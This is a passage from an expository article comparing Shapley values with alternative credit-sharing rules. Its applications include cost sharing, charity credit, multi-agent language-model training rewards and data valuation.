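Diffractor instead bases the division on an equilibrium, in which each player's fallback is the best response to the other's. This gives 5 and 5 in the running example. But many games have several equilibria, and Diffractor leaves open how to choose among them in a principled way.

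One reply in the comments denies that there is a problem and attributes people's dislike of threat-based values to empathy and morality. A player with empathy prefers not to harm others, which already weakens the threat. Morality reflects past bargains, so imagining a world of threats feels like breaking those agreements. Another comment argues that harsh threats need not be bluffs, because an agent that chooses its policy in advance can commit to carrying them out. It adds that equilibrium fallbacks also create bad incentives, since players could gain by changing their preferences before bargaining begins.

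The point about empathy is sound, but it applies only to players who have some. A selfish player 1 would still pay up to 1.5 for a weapon that produces nothing. That incentive is a good reason to keep threat-based values out of contracts, even if they correctly predict what a ruthless bargainer could extract.

### Cartels and partitions

With three or more players, assuming that everyone acts in their own interest isn't enough to fill in the table, because the players outside a group could act separately or together. Suppose three firms are planning a cartel. The market price is 10 minus their total output, and each unit costs firm A 2 to produce and firms B and C 4. As a cartel, they would have A produce everything and would earn 16 in total. If all three compete, A earns 9 and the others earn 1 each. If B and C merge, A earns 11.11 and the merged firm earns 1.78. A alone is therefore worth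 9 or 11.11, depending on whether B and C compete or merge.

A *partition function* records all of these possibilities. It gives each coalition a separate worth for every way in which the outsiders could group themselves. The number of entries grows very quickly: in a game with ten players, the other nine can group themselves in 21,147 ways around a single player. To compute ordinary Shapley shares, the analyst has to reduce these entries to one per coalition, and the choice affects the result:

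| Assumption about the outsiders | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do whatever hurts the coalition most | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| They compete separately | 11.11 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| They merge and compete | 11.56 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Threat-based value | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Under the first assumption, any outsider could flood the market, so every coalition without all three firms is worth zero. Kohlberg and Neyman object that the low-cost firm should surely get a larger share than the others. Their own value accounts for flooding the market costing a high-cost firm more. It follows the runway rule, so all three firms split 9, the profit that even a high-cost monopolist could earn, and A alone gets the remaining 7.

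Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, describe a similar problem in a cartel of four firms. Two firms that threaten to leave need to know whether the other two will stay together. Vohra and Ray derive the answer rather than assume it. They start with each player alone and work up to larger groups, using the results for the smaller groupings to decide which threats are credible. In some games, no efficient grouping passes this test, so the players never collect the full total that a Shapley calculation would divide.

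Vohra and Ray also treat group threats differently from the Shapley value. Suppose three players can earn 12 together, players 1 and 2 can earn 6 as a pair, and no other coalition can earn anything. The Shapley shares are 5, 5 and 2. Vohra and Ray's solution, with equal bargaining weights, gives each player 4, because players 1 and 2 already get 8 between them and wouldn't leave for 6. On their account, an outside option that nobody would take shouldn't affect the division.

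### GiveWell and the million-dollar donor

In 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell described a dilemma that arose when a donor told it about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should receive about $6 million in total, while the donor would have set the total as high as $8 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend $1 million less from other donors, and SCI would end up with $6 million instead of the $7 million it would have received if the donor had said nothing.

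A forum analysis from 2020 treats GiveWell and the donor as two players and finds a gap in the table. Nobody knows what the donor would have funded without GiveWell's research. To see how much this matters, suppose that every million dollars given to SCI is worth 1, that GiveWell alone can direct 6 million, and that the two together direct 7 million:

| What the donor would have funded without GiveWell | Donor's worth alone | GiveWell's share | Donor's share |
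|---|---|---|---|
| Something useless | 0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| A charity half as good as SCI | 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.75 |
| SCI | 1 | 6 | 1 |

SCI receives the same $7 million in all three rows, yet the donor's share doubles from the first row to the last. GiveWell gets less credit for its advice the better the donor would have chosen without it.

The pair's joint worth is uncertain too. If GiveWell responds to the gift by directing $1 million elsewhere, it depends on what that money achieves. The two parties also disagree about how much good a seventh million dollars would do at SCI, so they would fill in the table differently even if they agreed to use Shapley values instead of counterfactual impact.

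The analysis recommends that the parties split the gain from cooperation equally. For example, the donor could give part of the million to SCI and the rest to GiveDirectly, the charity GiveWell would otherwise fund. This is a sensible compromise, but they can't check that the split is equal without first agreeing on the values they dispute.

### What it means for an AI agent to be absent

Developers increasingly build teams of language-model agents, in which one agent might plan, others search or calculate, and another write the answer. The team gets a single reward for the result. To train each agent, developers want to know how much it contributed, and for that they have to decide what happens in its absence. Papers from 2026 use at least five definitions:

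- Delete the agent and run the team without it. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, call this *removal*. They compare it with *retention*, which keeps the agent and averages over the answers it might have given.
- Mask the agent's messages and keep the other agents' work as it was. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does this in a training method called SHARP.
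- Replace one message with another that the same agent might have written, and let the later agents finish the job. This is the approach of Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*.
- Leave the run alone and work out which agents' statements the answer rests on, as Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) do in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.
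- Replace an action with whatever a default policy would have done. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply this to the successive actions of a single agent.

An example from Ben-Gal and Tong shows how much the first two options, removal and retention, can differ. Two agents answer a question, and a router submits agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1. Suppose that both answers are correct, that each agent gets this question right 60% of the time, and that the router's choice doesn't depend on the answers. The credits for agents 1 and 2 are then:

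| Treatment of an absent agent | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Retention | 0.32 and 0.08 | 0.32 and 0.08 |

Under removal, each agent makes the other redundant. Under retention, the total to divide is only 0.4, the amount by which the reward exceeds its average of 0.6. Each agent's effect under retention is the same whether or not the other's answer is known, so the leave-one-out scores and Shapley values agree.

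### Credit for training a team

The scores used for training only have to push each agent, on average, in the direction that improves the team, so they don't have to add up to the reward. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that giving every agent the full reward does this, but with a lot of noise, because each agent's score also reflects the luck of all the others. Subtracting a quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own answer keeps the average direction and can reduce the noise. A leave-one-out score under removal subtracts such a quantity, which is what the team would have earned without the agent.

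A Shapley value under removal has no such guarantee, because it also averages in what the agent would add to smaller teams, and improving those teams may not improve the real one. Leave-one-out scores are a poor way to divide a payment, but in this setting they are the safer choice.

Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams of small language models on school mathematics problems. With three agents, contribution scores did no better than shared reward. With nine, an estimate of the leave-one-out score beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one of the higher learning rates, performance collapsed in four of ten agents trained on shared reward and in none of those trained on the estimated scores. The estimate had a less clear advantage over a much simpler rule that rewards only the agent whose answer the router picks, beating it in 21 of 30 comparisons. The router in this test picked at random,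 so agents could not learn to get picked over better ones, which is normally the simple rule's main flaw.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* gives the Shapley formula, but its method, SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy), approximates it with leave-one-out scores. Each worker agent's score is the correctness of the answer with that worker minus its correctness with the worker masked. The planner, which assigns the workers' tasks, gets a multiple of the average of their scores, with negative scores counted as zero. If two workers find the same crucial fact, both workers and the planner can score zero.

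The scores still seem useful for training. SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks that require search and reasoning, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar method that gives every agent the same reward. On MuSiQue, one of the four, leaving out the individual credits lowered the result from 50.76 to 47.00.

The diagnosis of the workers is less convincing. With SHARP, the share of helpful worker calls rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share of harmful ones fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. The remaining 83% or so scored zero, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that many of these calls could be redundant or neutral. But some may have been essential if workers were backing each other up.

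### Rerunning the team or reading the record

Deleting a message also changes what later agents read, and may give them a conversation that would never normally occur. Chen, Sun and colleagues prove that this can introduce an error that more runs cannot reduce. The error is the same for every message an agent might have written at that point, so it doesn't change which message ranks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

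C3 goes back to a message, tries several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish each time. A message's score is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives. The agent is always present and everything before the message stays fixed, so this score is neither a Shapley value nor the agent's leave-one-out score.

To test the scores, Chen, Sun and colleagues ran each alternative four times in a two-agent team and compared the resulting rankings with a reference based on 16 fresh runs. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A model trained to predict the rewards reached only 0.29. Training with C3 raised the team's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, to 82.8%, versus 74.5% for the better of two other methods.

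In a chain of ten agents, however, two halves of the data gave rankings of the first agent's messages with a correlation of only 0.01, because the choice of first message made almost no difference to the final reward. C3 also requires a record of everything the later agents can read, including tool results and stored memories.

Jiang and colleagues work from a single run of the agents. As in MaxShapley, a language model breaks the answer into scored points. It then traces each point back through the conversation to the agents whose statements support it. The method computes exact Shapley values, but for a game that a language model has inferred from that run.

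Jiang and colleagues tested this on 50 medical questions with a team of three agents, and ran all seven possible coalitions to get reference Shapley values. Their method's rankings correlated with the reference at 0.814, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out scores. Inferring the values took about a seventh as many model calls as computing the reference. The test was favourable to the method because the three agents worked independently on separate parts of each question, a case in which the theory predicts agreement.

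In four more complicated workflows, they corrupted one agent at a time and measured how much worse the answers became. The damage mostly matched the inferred values, but some agents that contributed little to a good answer could still ruin it. Player 1's threat of sabotage raises the same issue. A threat-based characteristic function would give such agents more credit, which might help someone looking for security risks but make no sense to someone paying for good work.

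### Sequences of actions

Li and colleagues treat each action in a sequence as a player. A coalition's worth is how much the reward falls when a default policy chooses the coalition's actions instead. They estimate actual Shapley values by sampling coalitions and simulating what would have happened.

The default policy works much like the baseline in feature attribution. Suppose an agent earns 1 by picking up a key and then opening a door. If the default policy would complete each step one time in ten, each action gets 0.495 of the credit. If it would pick up the key one time in ten but always open the door once it had the key, picking up the key gets 0.9 and opening the door gets 0.

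Li and colleagues found the same pattern in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent reached its goal in 13 steps. All the steps got similar credit when the default was random behaviour, though those after the door got somewhat less. The steps after the door got almost none when the default was a policy that walks towards the goal but ignores walls, because that policy would have taken them anyway. For training, they use the agent's current policy as the default, so an action earns credit for being better than the agent's usual choice.

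Their training method handled random noise better than the alternatives. Without noise, several older methods matched or beat it. In another task, where the agent had to resist tempting shortcuts, only their method still worked when the chain of correct actions was longer than ten. It needed fewer attempts, but each one required 16 extra simulations, so it didn't save computation overall.

### Alternatives that nobody used

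A programmer can often add a feature by using somebody else's library or by writing the code from scratch. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, ask whether credit for the finished work should depend on the version the programmer didn't choose. Suppose the version with the library is worth 1, all of it due to the library's author, and the programmer's own version is worth 0.1. If the Shapley value is applied to whichever version exists, the programmer gets 0 for using the library and 0.1 for ignoring it, and so gets more credit by writing the worse version.

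Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that this problem is hard to avoid. If shares are never negative, any rule that satisfies efficiency and additivity must ignore the unused alternatives. Adding the null-player and symmetry axioms leaves only the Shapley value of the version that exists. The theorem applies once the worth of each coalition is fixed, so an analyst can still use hypothetical cases to define those worths, as all the methods for AI agents do.

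Dropping additivity makes better incentives possible. One non-additive rule divides the value equally among everyone who contributes to at least one version. The programmer would then get 0.5 for using the library and 0.05 for writing the code alone, so they would choose the better version. But the rule would also give the library's author 0.05 even for a program that doesn't use the library.

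## Is the Shapley value the right average?

Doron-Arad and Mossel's non-additive rule keeps the worth of every coalition the same and changes only how shares are calculated from those worths. Other researchers have dropped or replaced each of the remaining axioms.

The choice of averaging rule matters only if a player adds different amounts to different coalitions. With marginal expectations, feature 1 of the model f(x) = x₁ adds the same amount whether it joins first or second, so any weighted average gives it the same share. With conditional expectations, if both features equal 1 and their correlation is 0.8, feature 1 adds 1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second. Shapley's equal weights give it 0.6, and other weights could give it anything from 0.2 to 1.

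### What additivity means for an explanation

Additivity makes clear sense for money, such as the construction and pumping parts of the water bill. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that adding two games means much when the players are features. They quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They accept that it suits additive models. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, so by additivity its shares are the averages of the trees' shares. But if two models' log-odds add up to a third model's, their probabilities don't, so additivity doesn't determine how the shares of those probabilities are related.

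Kumar and colleagues show what additivity contributes by considering a rule without it. Features that add nothing get nothing, and the others split the total equally. For the earlier model f = 100x + y at (1, 1), this rule gives each feature 25.25, whereas the Shapley value gives 50 to x and 0.5 to y. Additivity therefore makes Shapley shares informative about a linear model.

They then point out that the Shapley value gives the same result as the equal split when a model multiplies independent features that average zero. The expected prediction is zero until every feature is known, so all features get the same share whatever their values. With two features at 10 and 0.5, the prediction is 5 and each gets 2.5. Raising the second feature by 1 would add 10 to the prediction, but raising the first by 1 would add only 0.5. Equal shares are reasonable as credit, since neither feature changes the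 expected prediction alone, but they don't show which input to change.

Kumar and colleagues also question averaging over every joining order. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it has either of two mutations and the temperature is right. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley shares are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Lipton argues that people prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The leave-one-out scores, 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation, match that preference.

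### Monotonicity in place of additivity

Young's 1985 theorem keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces additivity with *monotonicity*. This axiom requires that a player's share not fall if a change to the game lowers none of that player's marginal contributions.

Suppose a developer changes the model f = 100x + y to f = 200x + y. Feature y contributes the same amount as before, but under the equal split its share rises from 25.25 to 50.25. Monotonicity rules this out, which is easy to accept when comparing two versions of a model. But because monotonicity is a condition on comparisons, it has little force for someone who wants to explain a single prediction on its own.

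In the 2017 SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee call monotonicity *consistency* and claim that it singles out the Shapley value even without symmetry. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* corrects this. Without symmetry, an average over the joining orders with any fixed weights satisfies their conditions.

In its example, an analyst puts a health worker's risk of having COVID-19 at 10% before seeing any evidence. The worker has no cough, a fever and a positive nasal swab, which together raise the estimate to 98%. Clinics rarely take a swab before checking for a cough and fever, so the analyst might count only the orders in which the swab comes last. The shares, in percentage points, are then:

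| Evidence | All six orders | Swab last |
|---|---|---|
| No cough | −3.3 | −5 |
| Fever | 7.2 | 10 |
| Positive swab | 84.2 | 83 |

Both columns divide the same rise of 88 points. The second better describes how much a clinic learns from a fever check in practice, because a fever adds little once the clinic knows the swab result.

### Efficiency on its own

Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that efficiency is the axiom that matters for explanations, because it ties the shares to the quantity being explained. They also consider the choice of allocation rule less important than the choice of characteristic function, which the axioms do not govern.

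Efficiency alone is a very weak requirement, since it would let the three towns charge the whole bill of 10.6 million to C, the smallest. Il Idrissi and colleagues avoid such results by recommending two families of rules. One puts weights on the joining orders, and the other lets the members of each coalition split its dividend unequally. Both families give null players nothing, and both are additive if the analyst fixes the weights in advance. In practice, their proposal relaxes symmetry and keeps much of what the other axioms require.

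When features are strongly correlated, the averaging rule can matter as much as the characteristic function. For f(x) = x₁, switching from conditional to marginal expectations raises feature 1's share from 0.6 to 1. Keeping conditional expectations but changing the weights on the two orders in which features are added can move that share anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

By contrast, *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) drops the efficiency requirement. It assigns values to training data, often to find bad records, and that task needs only a ranking. The disagreement arises because the values must add up to a total when they explain a prediction or divide a bill, but not when they are used to find wrong labels.

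### Weighting coalitions by size

Without efficiency, the other three axioms allow a whole family of rules, the semivalues. Each has the form

φᵢ = Σ wₖ × (average marginal contribution of i to coalitions of k others)

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and the weights wₖ sum to 1. In the table, C(n − 1, k) is the number of coalitions of k others and B is the beta function, a standard function from probability theory. The last column gives the total weight on coalitions of fewer than 50 others when there are 200 players.

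| Rule | Weight wₖ | Weight below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/n | 25% |
| Banzhaf | C(n − 1, k) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | Almost 0 |
| Beta(α, β) | C(n − 1, k) × B(k + β, n − k − 1 + α) / B(α, β) | 99% for Beta(16, 1) |
| Leave-one-out | 1 for k = n − 1, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf value is the plain average over coalitions, so small coalitions contribute little to it because there are few of them. In the Beta Shapley family, Beta(α, β), the Shapley value is Beta(1, 1), and raising α shifts weight towards small coalitions.

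Kwon and Zou favour small coalitions because adding a data point hardly changes a model already trained on many, and random differences between coalitions easily hide such a small effect. When they flipped 10% of the labels in datasets of 200 points, correctly labelled points clearly added more than mislabelled ones to small coalitions, but the two groups were indistinguishable in coalitions of more than about 150 points.

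They then compared the rules on 15 datasets, using logistic regression. They measured how well each rule found flipped labels with the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Beta(16, 1) averaged 0.458, Data Shapley 0.411 and leave-one-out 0.178. They also trained models on a quarter of the data, picking high-valued points more often. Average accuracy was 75.7% with Beta(16, 1), 74.9% with Data Shapley, 72.2% with random selection and 56.4% with leave-one-out.

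Data Shapley did slightly better than the alternatives when the worst points were removed one by one from the full dataset. Contributions to large coalitions are more relevant in this test because the remaining dataset stays large for most of the process. The best weights therefore depend on the size of the dataset under consideration, which the Shapley axioms don't take into account.

### Stable rankings from noisy training

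In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) choose the weights to reduce the effect of randomness in training. They valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

A leave-one-out score compares two training runs, one with all the data and one without the point being scored, so noise in either run directly affects the score. The Shapley value gives this comparison a weight of 1/n and another 1/n to the comparison between training on the point alone and training on no data. The Banzhaf value weights all 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons equally, so the noise tends to average out.

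Wang and Jia prove that no semivalue has a larger *safety margin* than the Banzhaf value. The safety margin is the smallest total change to the coalitions' scores that could reverse the ranking of two data points that the original scores clearly separate. With 20 data points, the margin is 13 times that of leave-one-out for the Shapley value and 512 times for the Banzhaf value. These figures assume that all of the roughly one million coalitions are scored, and the Banzhaf value's advantage is smaller when only a sample is.

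A stable ranking can still be a bad one. For example, ranking the images alphabetically would give a correlation of 1 between runs. Wang and Jia therefore tested the rules with neural networks on 13 datasets. When they weighted training points by value, the Banzhaf value gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 datasets, though often by a small margin. It was best at finding flipped labels on only six. They describe it as the best overall at that task, but Data Shapley has a higher average F1-score, 0.35 against 0.33.

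These results also weaken the case for Beta(16, 1). On the nine datasets where Wang and Jia computed every rule, Beta(16, 1) averaged 0.38, compared with 0.44 for Data Shapley. The advantage Kwon and Zou found in giving small coalitions more weight may therefore depend on their use of logistic regression, although the two studies also used different procedures for flagging points.

The rule can also affect how much the choice of performance measure matters. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued the same data twice, once with accuracy as the characteristic function and once with the F1-score. They compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four of their eight datasets show the range:

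| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The Banzhaf rankings agreed better on seven of the eight datasets, all but Pol. On the Credit data, switching between two respectable measures would reverse the order of nearly three-quarters of all pairs of records ranked by Shapley value. Tamine and colleagues suggest checking for such reversals before relying on any ranking.

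### Joining orders that follow causes

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep efficiency and drop symmetry. Symmetry forces features that carry the same information to share credit equally, even when one is known to cause the other. Their rule replaces the plain average over joining orders with a weighted one:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × (marginal contribution of i in order π)

where the weights w(π) are never negative and sum to 1. To explain a prediction by root causes, they count only orders in which causes come before their effects. To explain it by immediate causes, they count only the reverse.

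In the bicycle example, the ordinary Shapley shares are 0.4 for the season and 0.6 for the temperature. The first choice gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives 0 and 1.

Frye and colleagues tried the root-cause version on a neural network that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before the eight other features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Because sex joined before marital status, occupation and working hours, it got credit for the information it carries about them.

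This is useful for studying how income differs between men and women, but it doesn't show that the model uses the sex field. For questions of discrimination, Frye and colleagues use an order closer to the immediate-cause version. If the features an auditor accepts as legitimate grounds join first, sex gets credit only for what they leave unexplained.

Kumar and colleagues object that the shares depend heavily on how much the analyst knows. For the same model and data, an analyst who does not know whether seasons affect temperatures gives the season a share of 0.4, while one who knows that they do gives it 0.8. This is a problem for anyone who wants the shares to describe only the model, but less so for someone asking about root causes, because any answer to that question requires causal assumptions.

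Changing the orders also can't do everything a causal characteristic function can. If a third factor influences both features, neither has to come first, so the asymmetric shares stay at 0.4 and 0.6. In that case, Heskes and colleagues' causal version gives the unused feature nothing. Current versions of *shapr* can compute both asymmetric and causal Shapley values.

### Sharing in proportion

Engineers who divide a model's variance have a name for the credit that goes to correlated but unused inputs: "Shapley's joke". *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* removes it by changing how players split what they produce together. With two players, the surplus is what they achieve jointly beyond the sum of their separate worths. The Shapley value gives each player half of it. The *proportional value* divides it in proportion to their separate worths:

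φᵢ = v(i) + [ v(i) / (v(1) + v(2)) ] × surplus

Proportional marginal effects apply this idea after replacing the worth of each coalition S with the loss from removing it, v(N) − v(N without S). This replacement changes proportional shares but not Shapley shares.

In the earlier example, where f(x) = x₁ and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, removing feature 1 loses 0.36 of the variance, because feature 2 still accounts for 0.64. Removing feature 2 loses nothing. These losses leave a surplus of 0.64. Splitting it equally gives the Shapley shares of 0.68 and 0.32, while splitting it in proportion to the losses gives all of it to feature 1.

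The paper's own example adds an independent feature. The model is x₁ + x₂, all three features have variance 1, and the unused feature 3 has a correlation of ρ with feature 1. The Shapley shares of the variance are 1/2 − ρ²/4, 1/2 and ρ²/4. With ρ = 0.8:

| Feature | Shapley | Proportional marginal effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1, used and correlated with 3 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 2, used and independent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
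| 3, unused | 0.16 | 0 |

The two rules also differ when the model uses every feature. In the model x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, suppose features 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.9 and feature 1 is independent of both. The Shapley value assigns 52% of the variance to feature 2 and 42% to feature 3. The proportional rule assigns them 85% and 9%, dividing their combined share in proportion to their squared coefficients.

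Proportional sharing violates monotonicity. Suppose two players are worth 60 and 20 alone and 100 together, so the proportional value gives them 75 and 25. If the first player's worth alone rises to 80 and the joint worth to 120, the second player still adds 20 when it joins first and 40 when it joins second, but its share falls to 24. The Shapley value gives it 30 in both cases.

The two rules treat players equally in different senses. Under the Shapley value, any two players gain the same amount from each other's participation, while under the proportional value they gain by the same percentage. In the water bill, under the Shapley value, C's participation saves A 0.267 million, and A's participation saves C the same amount.

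The rule also requires worths that are never negative and never fall as a coalition grows. Variance meets this condition, but single predictions often don't. Nor does the rule solve concealed dependence. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make nearly the same predictions, yet the rule assigns all the variance to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* recommends computing both sets of shares. Together, they would show that the model ignores feature 3 above even though it carries information about the output.

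### Reporting a joint effect

Shapley and proportional shares both have to divide among individual players the value that they produce only together. An *interaction index* lists that value separately. For the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with a baseline of zeros and the input (2, 1), the Shapley shares are 3 and 2. An interaction index assigns 2 to feature 1, 1 to feature 2 and 2 to the pair. For Kumar and colleagues' product of 10 and 0.5, it assigns 0 to each feature and 5 to the pair, which describes the model much better than Shapley shares of 2.5 each.

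With more players, the interaction between i and j can depend on who else is present. For a coalition S without them, it is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

For towns A and B, this is −0.4 million without C and −1.2 million with C. The *Shapley interaction index* averages the two to −0.8 million. The same calculation gives −0.4 million for the pair A and C, and −0.8 million for the pair B and C. The three values sum to −2.0 million, although the towns save only 1.6 million by cooperating. This is because 0.8 million of the saving requires all three towns, and the index counts half of that amount in each of the three pairs.

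The *Shapley–Taylor index* instead splits that saving equally among the pairs. Its values are −0.667, −0.267 and −0.667, which do sum to −1.6. So an index that stops at pairs must still divide up the effects of larger groups, and different indices do this differently. Reporting every group separately would avoid this, but ten features would need 1,023 numbers. Interaction indices are useful for explanations, but towns sharing a bill still need one amount each.

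### Credit for the past and choices about the future

Charities often judge their work by leave-one-out scores, which they call counterfactual impact. Nuño Sempere argued in 2019 that Shapley values are better. One practical reason, from the EA Forum's topic page *Shapley values*, is that if several organisations each act on their counterfactual impact, they can count the same good more than once.

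Suppose a vaccination campaign is worth 12 and needs a grant from each of two foundations. Each foundation can report a counterfactual impact of 12, because the campaign would not happen without its grant, and the two reports total 24. The Shapley shares are 6 each. They are the better figures for anyone adding up annual reports, because they sum to the campaign's value of 12.

Now suppose the foundations use the same figures to decide what to fund, and each could instead pay for a clinic worth 8 on its own:

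| Situation | Leave-one-out recommends | Shapley share recommends | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are undecided, and each expects the other to join the campaign | Campaign (12 over 8) | Clinic (8 over 6) | Two clinics (16 over 12) |
| The other has already paid for its half of the campaign | Campaign (12 over 8) | Clinic (8 over 6) | Campaign (12 over 8) |

Leave-one-out scores lead to the wrong decision in the first case, and Shapley shares lead to the wrong decision in the second. Defenders of Shapley values reply that a foundation that has already paid is no longer a player. That fixes the second case, but only because the game then has one player, whose Shapley value equals its leave-one-out score. In the first case, two foundations that talk to each other can compare 16 with 12 without working out anybody's share.

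In his forum post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim argued that counterfactual reasoning makes funders uncooperative and proposed Shapley values as the remedy. A useful test from the discussion below the post involves three teams that could each try to develop a vaccine at a cost of 2. Each team has an independent 50% chance of success, and having at least one vaccine is worth 8.

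| Teams that try | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

It would be best for one or two teams to try. If all three try, each team's Shapley share of the net benefit is 1/3. That share is positive, so teams guided by it would all try. If each team instead assumes that the other two will certainly try, its own attempt adds 1 at a cost of 2, so none of them tries.

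One commenter replied that a positive share only shows that joining beats doing nothing, and that teams should compare their share per unit of cost with other uses of the money. Here each team's share of the expected benefit is 7/3 for a cost of 2, so each team would still join even if the money could do 2 units of good elsewhere. Too many boats fish a lake for the same reason, because a new boat gets an average catch but takes part of it from the others.

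Another commenter suspected that Shapley values could even favor pushing a paramedic aside to treat a patient badly, and they can. Suppose the paramedic's treatment is worth 10 and a bystander's is worth 6, and if the bystander interferes, the patient gets only the bystander's treatment. The bystander adds 6 if counted first and −4 if counted second, so interfering earns a Shapley share of +1, while standing back earns zero. The leave-one-out score for interfering is −4, which is the right guide because the paramedic is already there.

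Manheim conceded that "Shapley values are the wrong tool" for such choices and edited the post, but also objected that telling funders to estimate counterfactuals better doesn't explain how they should cooperate when each reacts to the others. This is a fair complaint. In the vaccine example, each team's best choice depends on what the other two will do, and the team can't learn that from any average of marginal contributions.

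## Allocations that no group would refuse

The core is the set of allocations that give no group of players a reason to refuse to take part. It differs from averages of marginal contributions, which are based on what each player adds.

### When the core is empty

The three towns can choose among many such allocations, but other groups of players may have none. In an example from Young and colleagues, seven users save 63 by sharing a facility, and any five of them could save 48 without the other two. An equal split of the 63 gives any five users 45, which is less than they could save on their own. Any other split gives some group of five even less, so at least one group always does better by leaving.

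In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found a general test for whether the core is empty. The test gives each coalition a weight of zero or more, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. The core is empty exactly when some choice of weights makes the weighted sum of the coalitions' worths larger than the worth of the grand coalition. Each of the seven users belongs to 15 of the 21 possible groups of five, so a weight of 1/15 on every group of five and 0 on all other coalitions meets the condition. Each group of five is worth 48, so the weighted sum is 21 × 48/15 = 67.2. This is more than the grand coalition's worth of 63, so the core is empty.

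If the savings are convex, as they are for the three towns, the core always contains the Shapley value and so is never empty. In any joining order, the members of a coalition S together pay at most c(S). If only they had joined, in the same order, each would have arrived at a group no larger than in the full order and paid at least as much, and their payments would have totalled c(S). Every joining order therefore gives an allocation in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these allocations, so it is in the core too.

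Shapley showed in 1971 that the corners of a convex game's core are the allocations that result when players join one at a time and each receives the value it adds. The Shapley value is the average of these allocations over all joining orders, so it lies at the centre of the core. The three towns' core has five corners because two of the six joining orders give the same bills.

Without convexity, the Shapley value can lie outside the core even when the core isn't empty. Lemaire, in *An Application of Game Theory*, gives an example with three players who each cost 12 to serve alone. Serving players 1 and 2 together costs 12, serving either of them with player 3 costs 20, and serving all three costs 23. The Shapley shares are 6.33, 6.33 and 10.33, so players 1 and 2 together pay 12.67, although they could be served as a pair for 12. No group would refuse shares of 6, 6 and 11.

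### Minimising the largest complaint

A coalition's *complaint* is what it pays minus its stand-alone cost. A negative complaint is the amount the coalition saves by staying. The *least core* is the set of allocations that make the largest complaint as small as possible. Finding one is a linear program:

minimise e, subject to x(S) ≤ c(S) + e for every coalition S except the grand coalition, and x(N) = c(N)

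where x(S) is the total that the members of S pay. If the core is empty, e is positive, and Young and colleagues interpret it as the smallest uniform tax on breakaway groups that would keep everyone together. In the earlier game where any two of three players can win a prize of 1, the least core gives each player a third, and each pair has a complaint of 1/3.

Several allocations can have the same largest complaint. The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, chooses among them by minimising the second-largest complaint, then the third-largest, and so on until only one allocation remains.

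For the three towns, the least core contains a single allocation, which is therefore the nucleolus. A pays 5.967 million dollars, B 3.667 million and C 0.967 million. Each town saves 0.533 million compared with going alone, and every pair saves more than that compared with its own best plan. Under the Shapley value, A and C save only 0.467 million each, so the nucleolus lowers their bills and raises B's.

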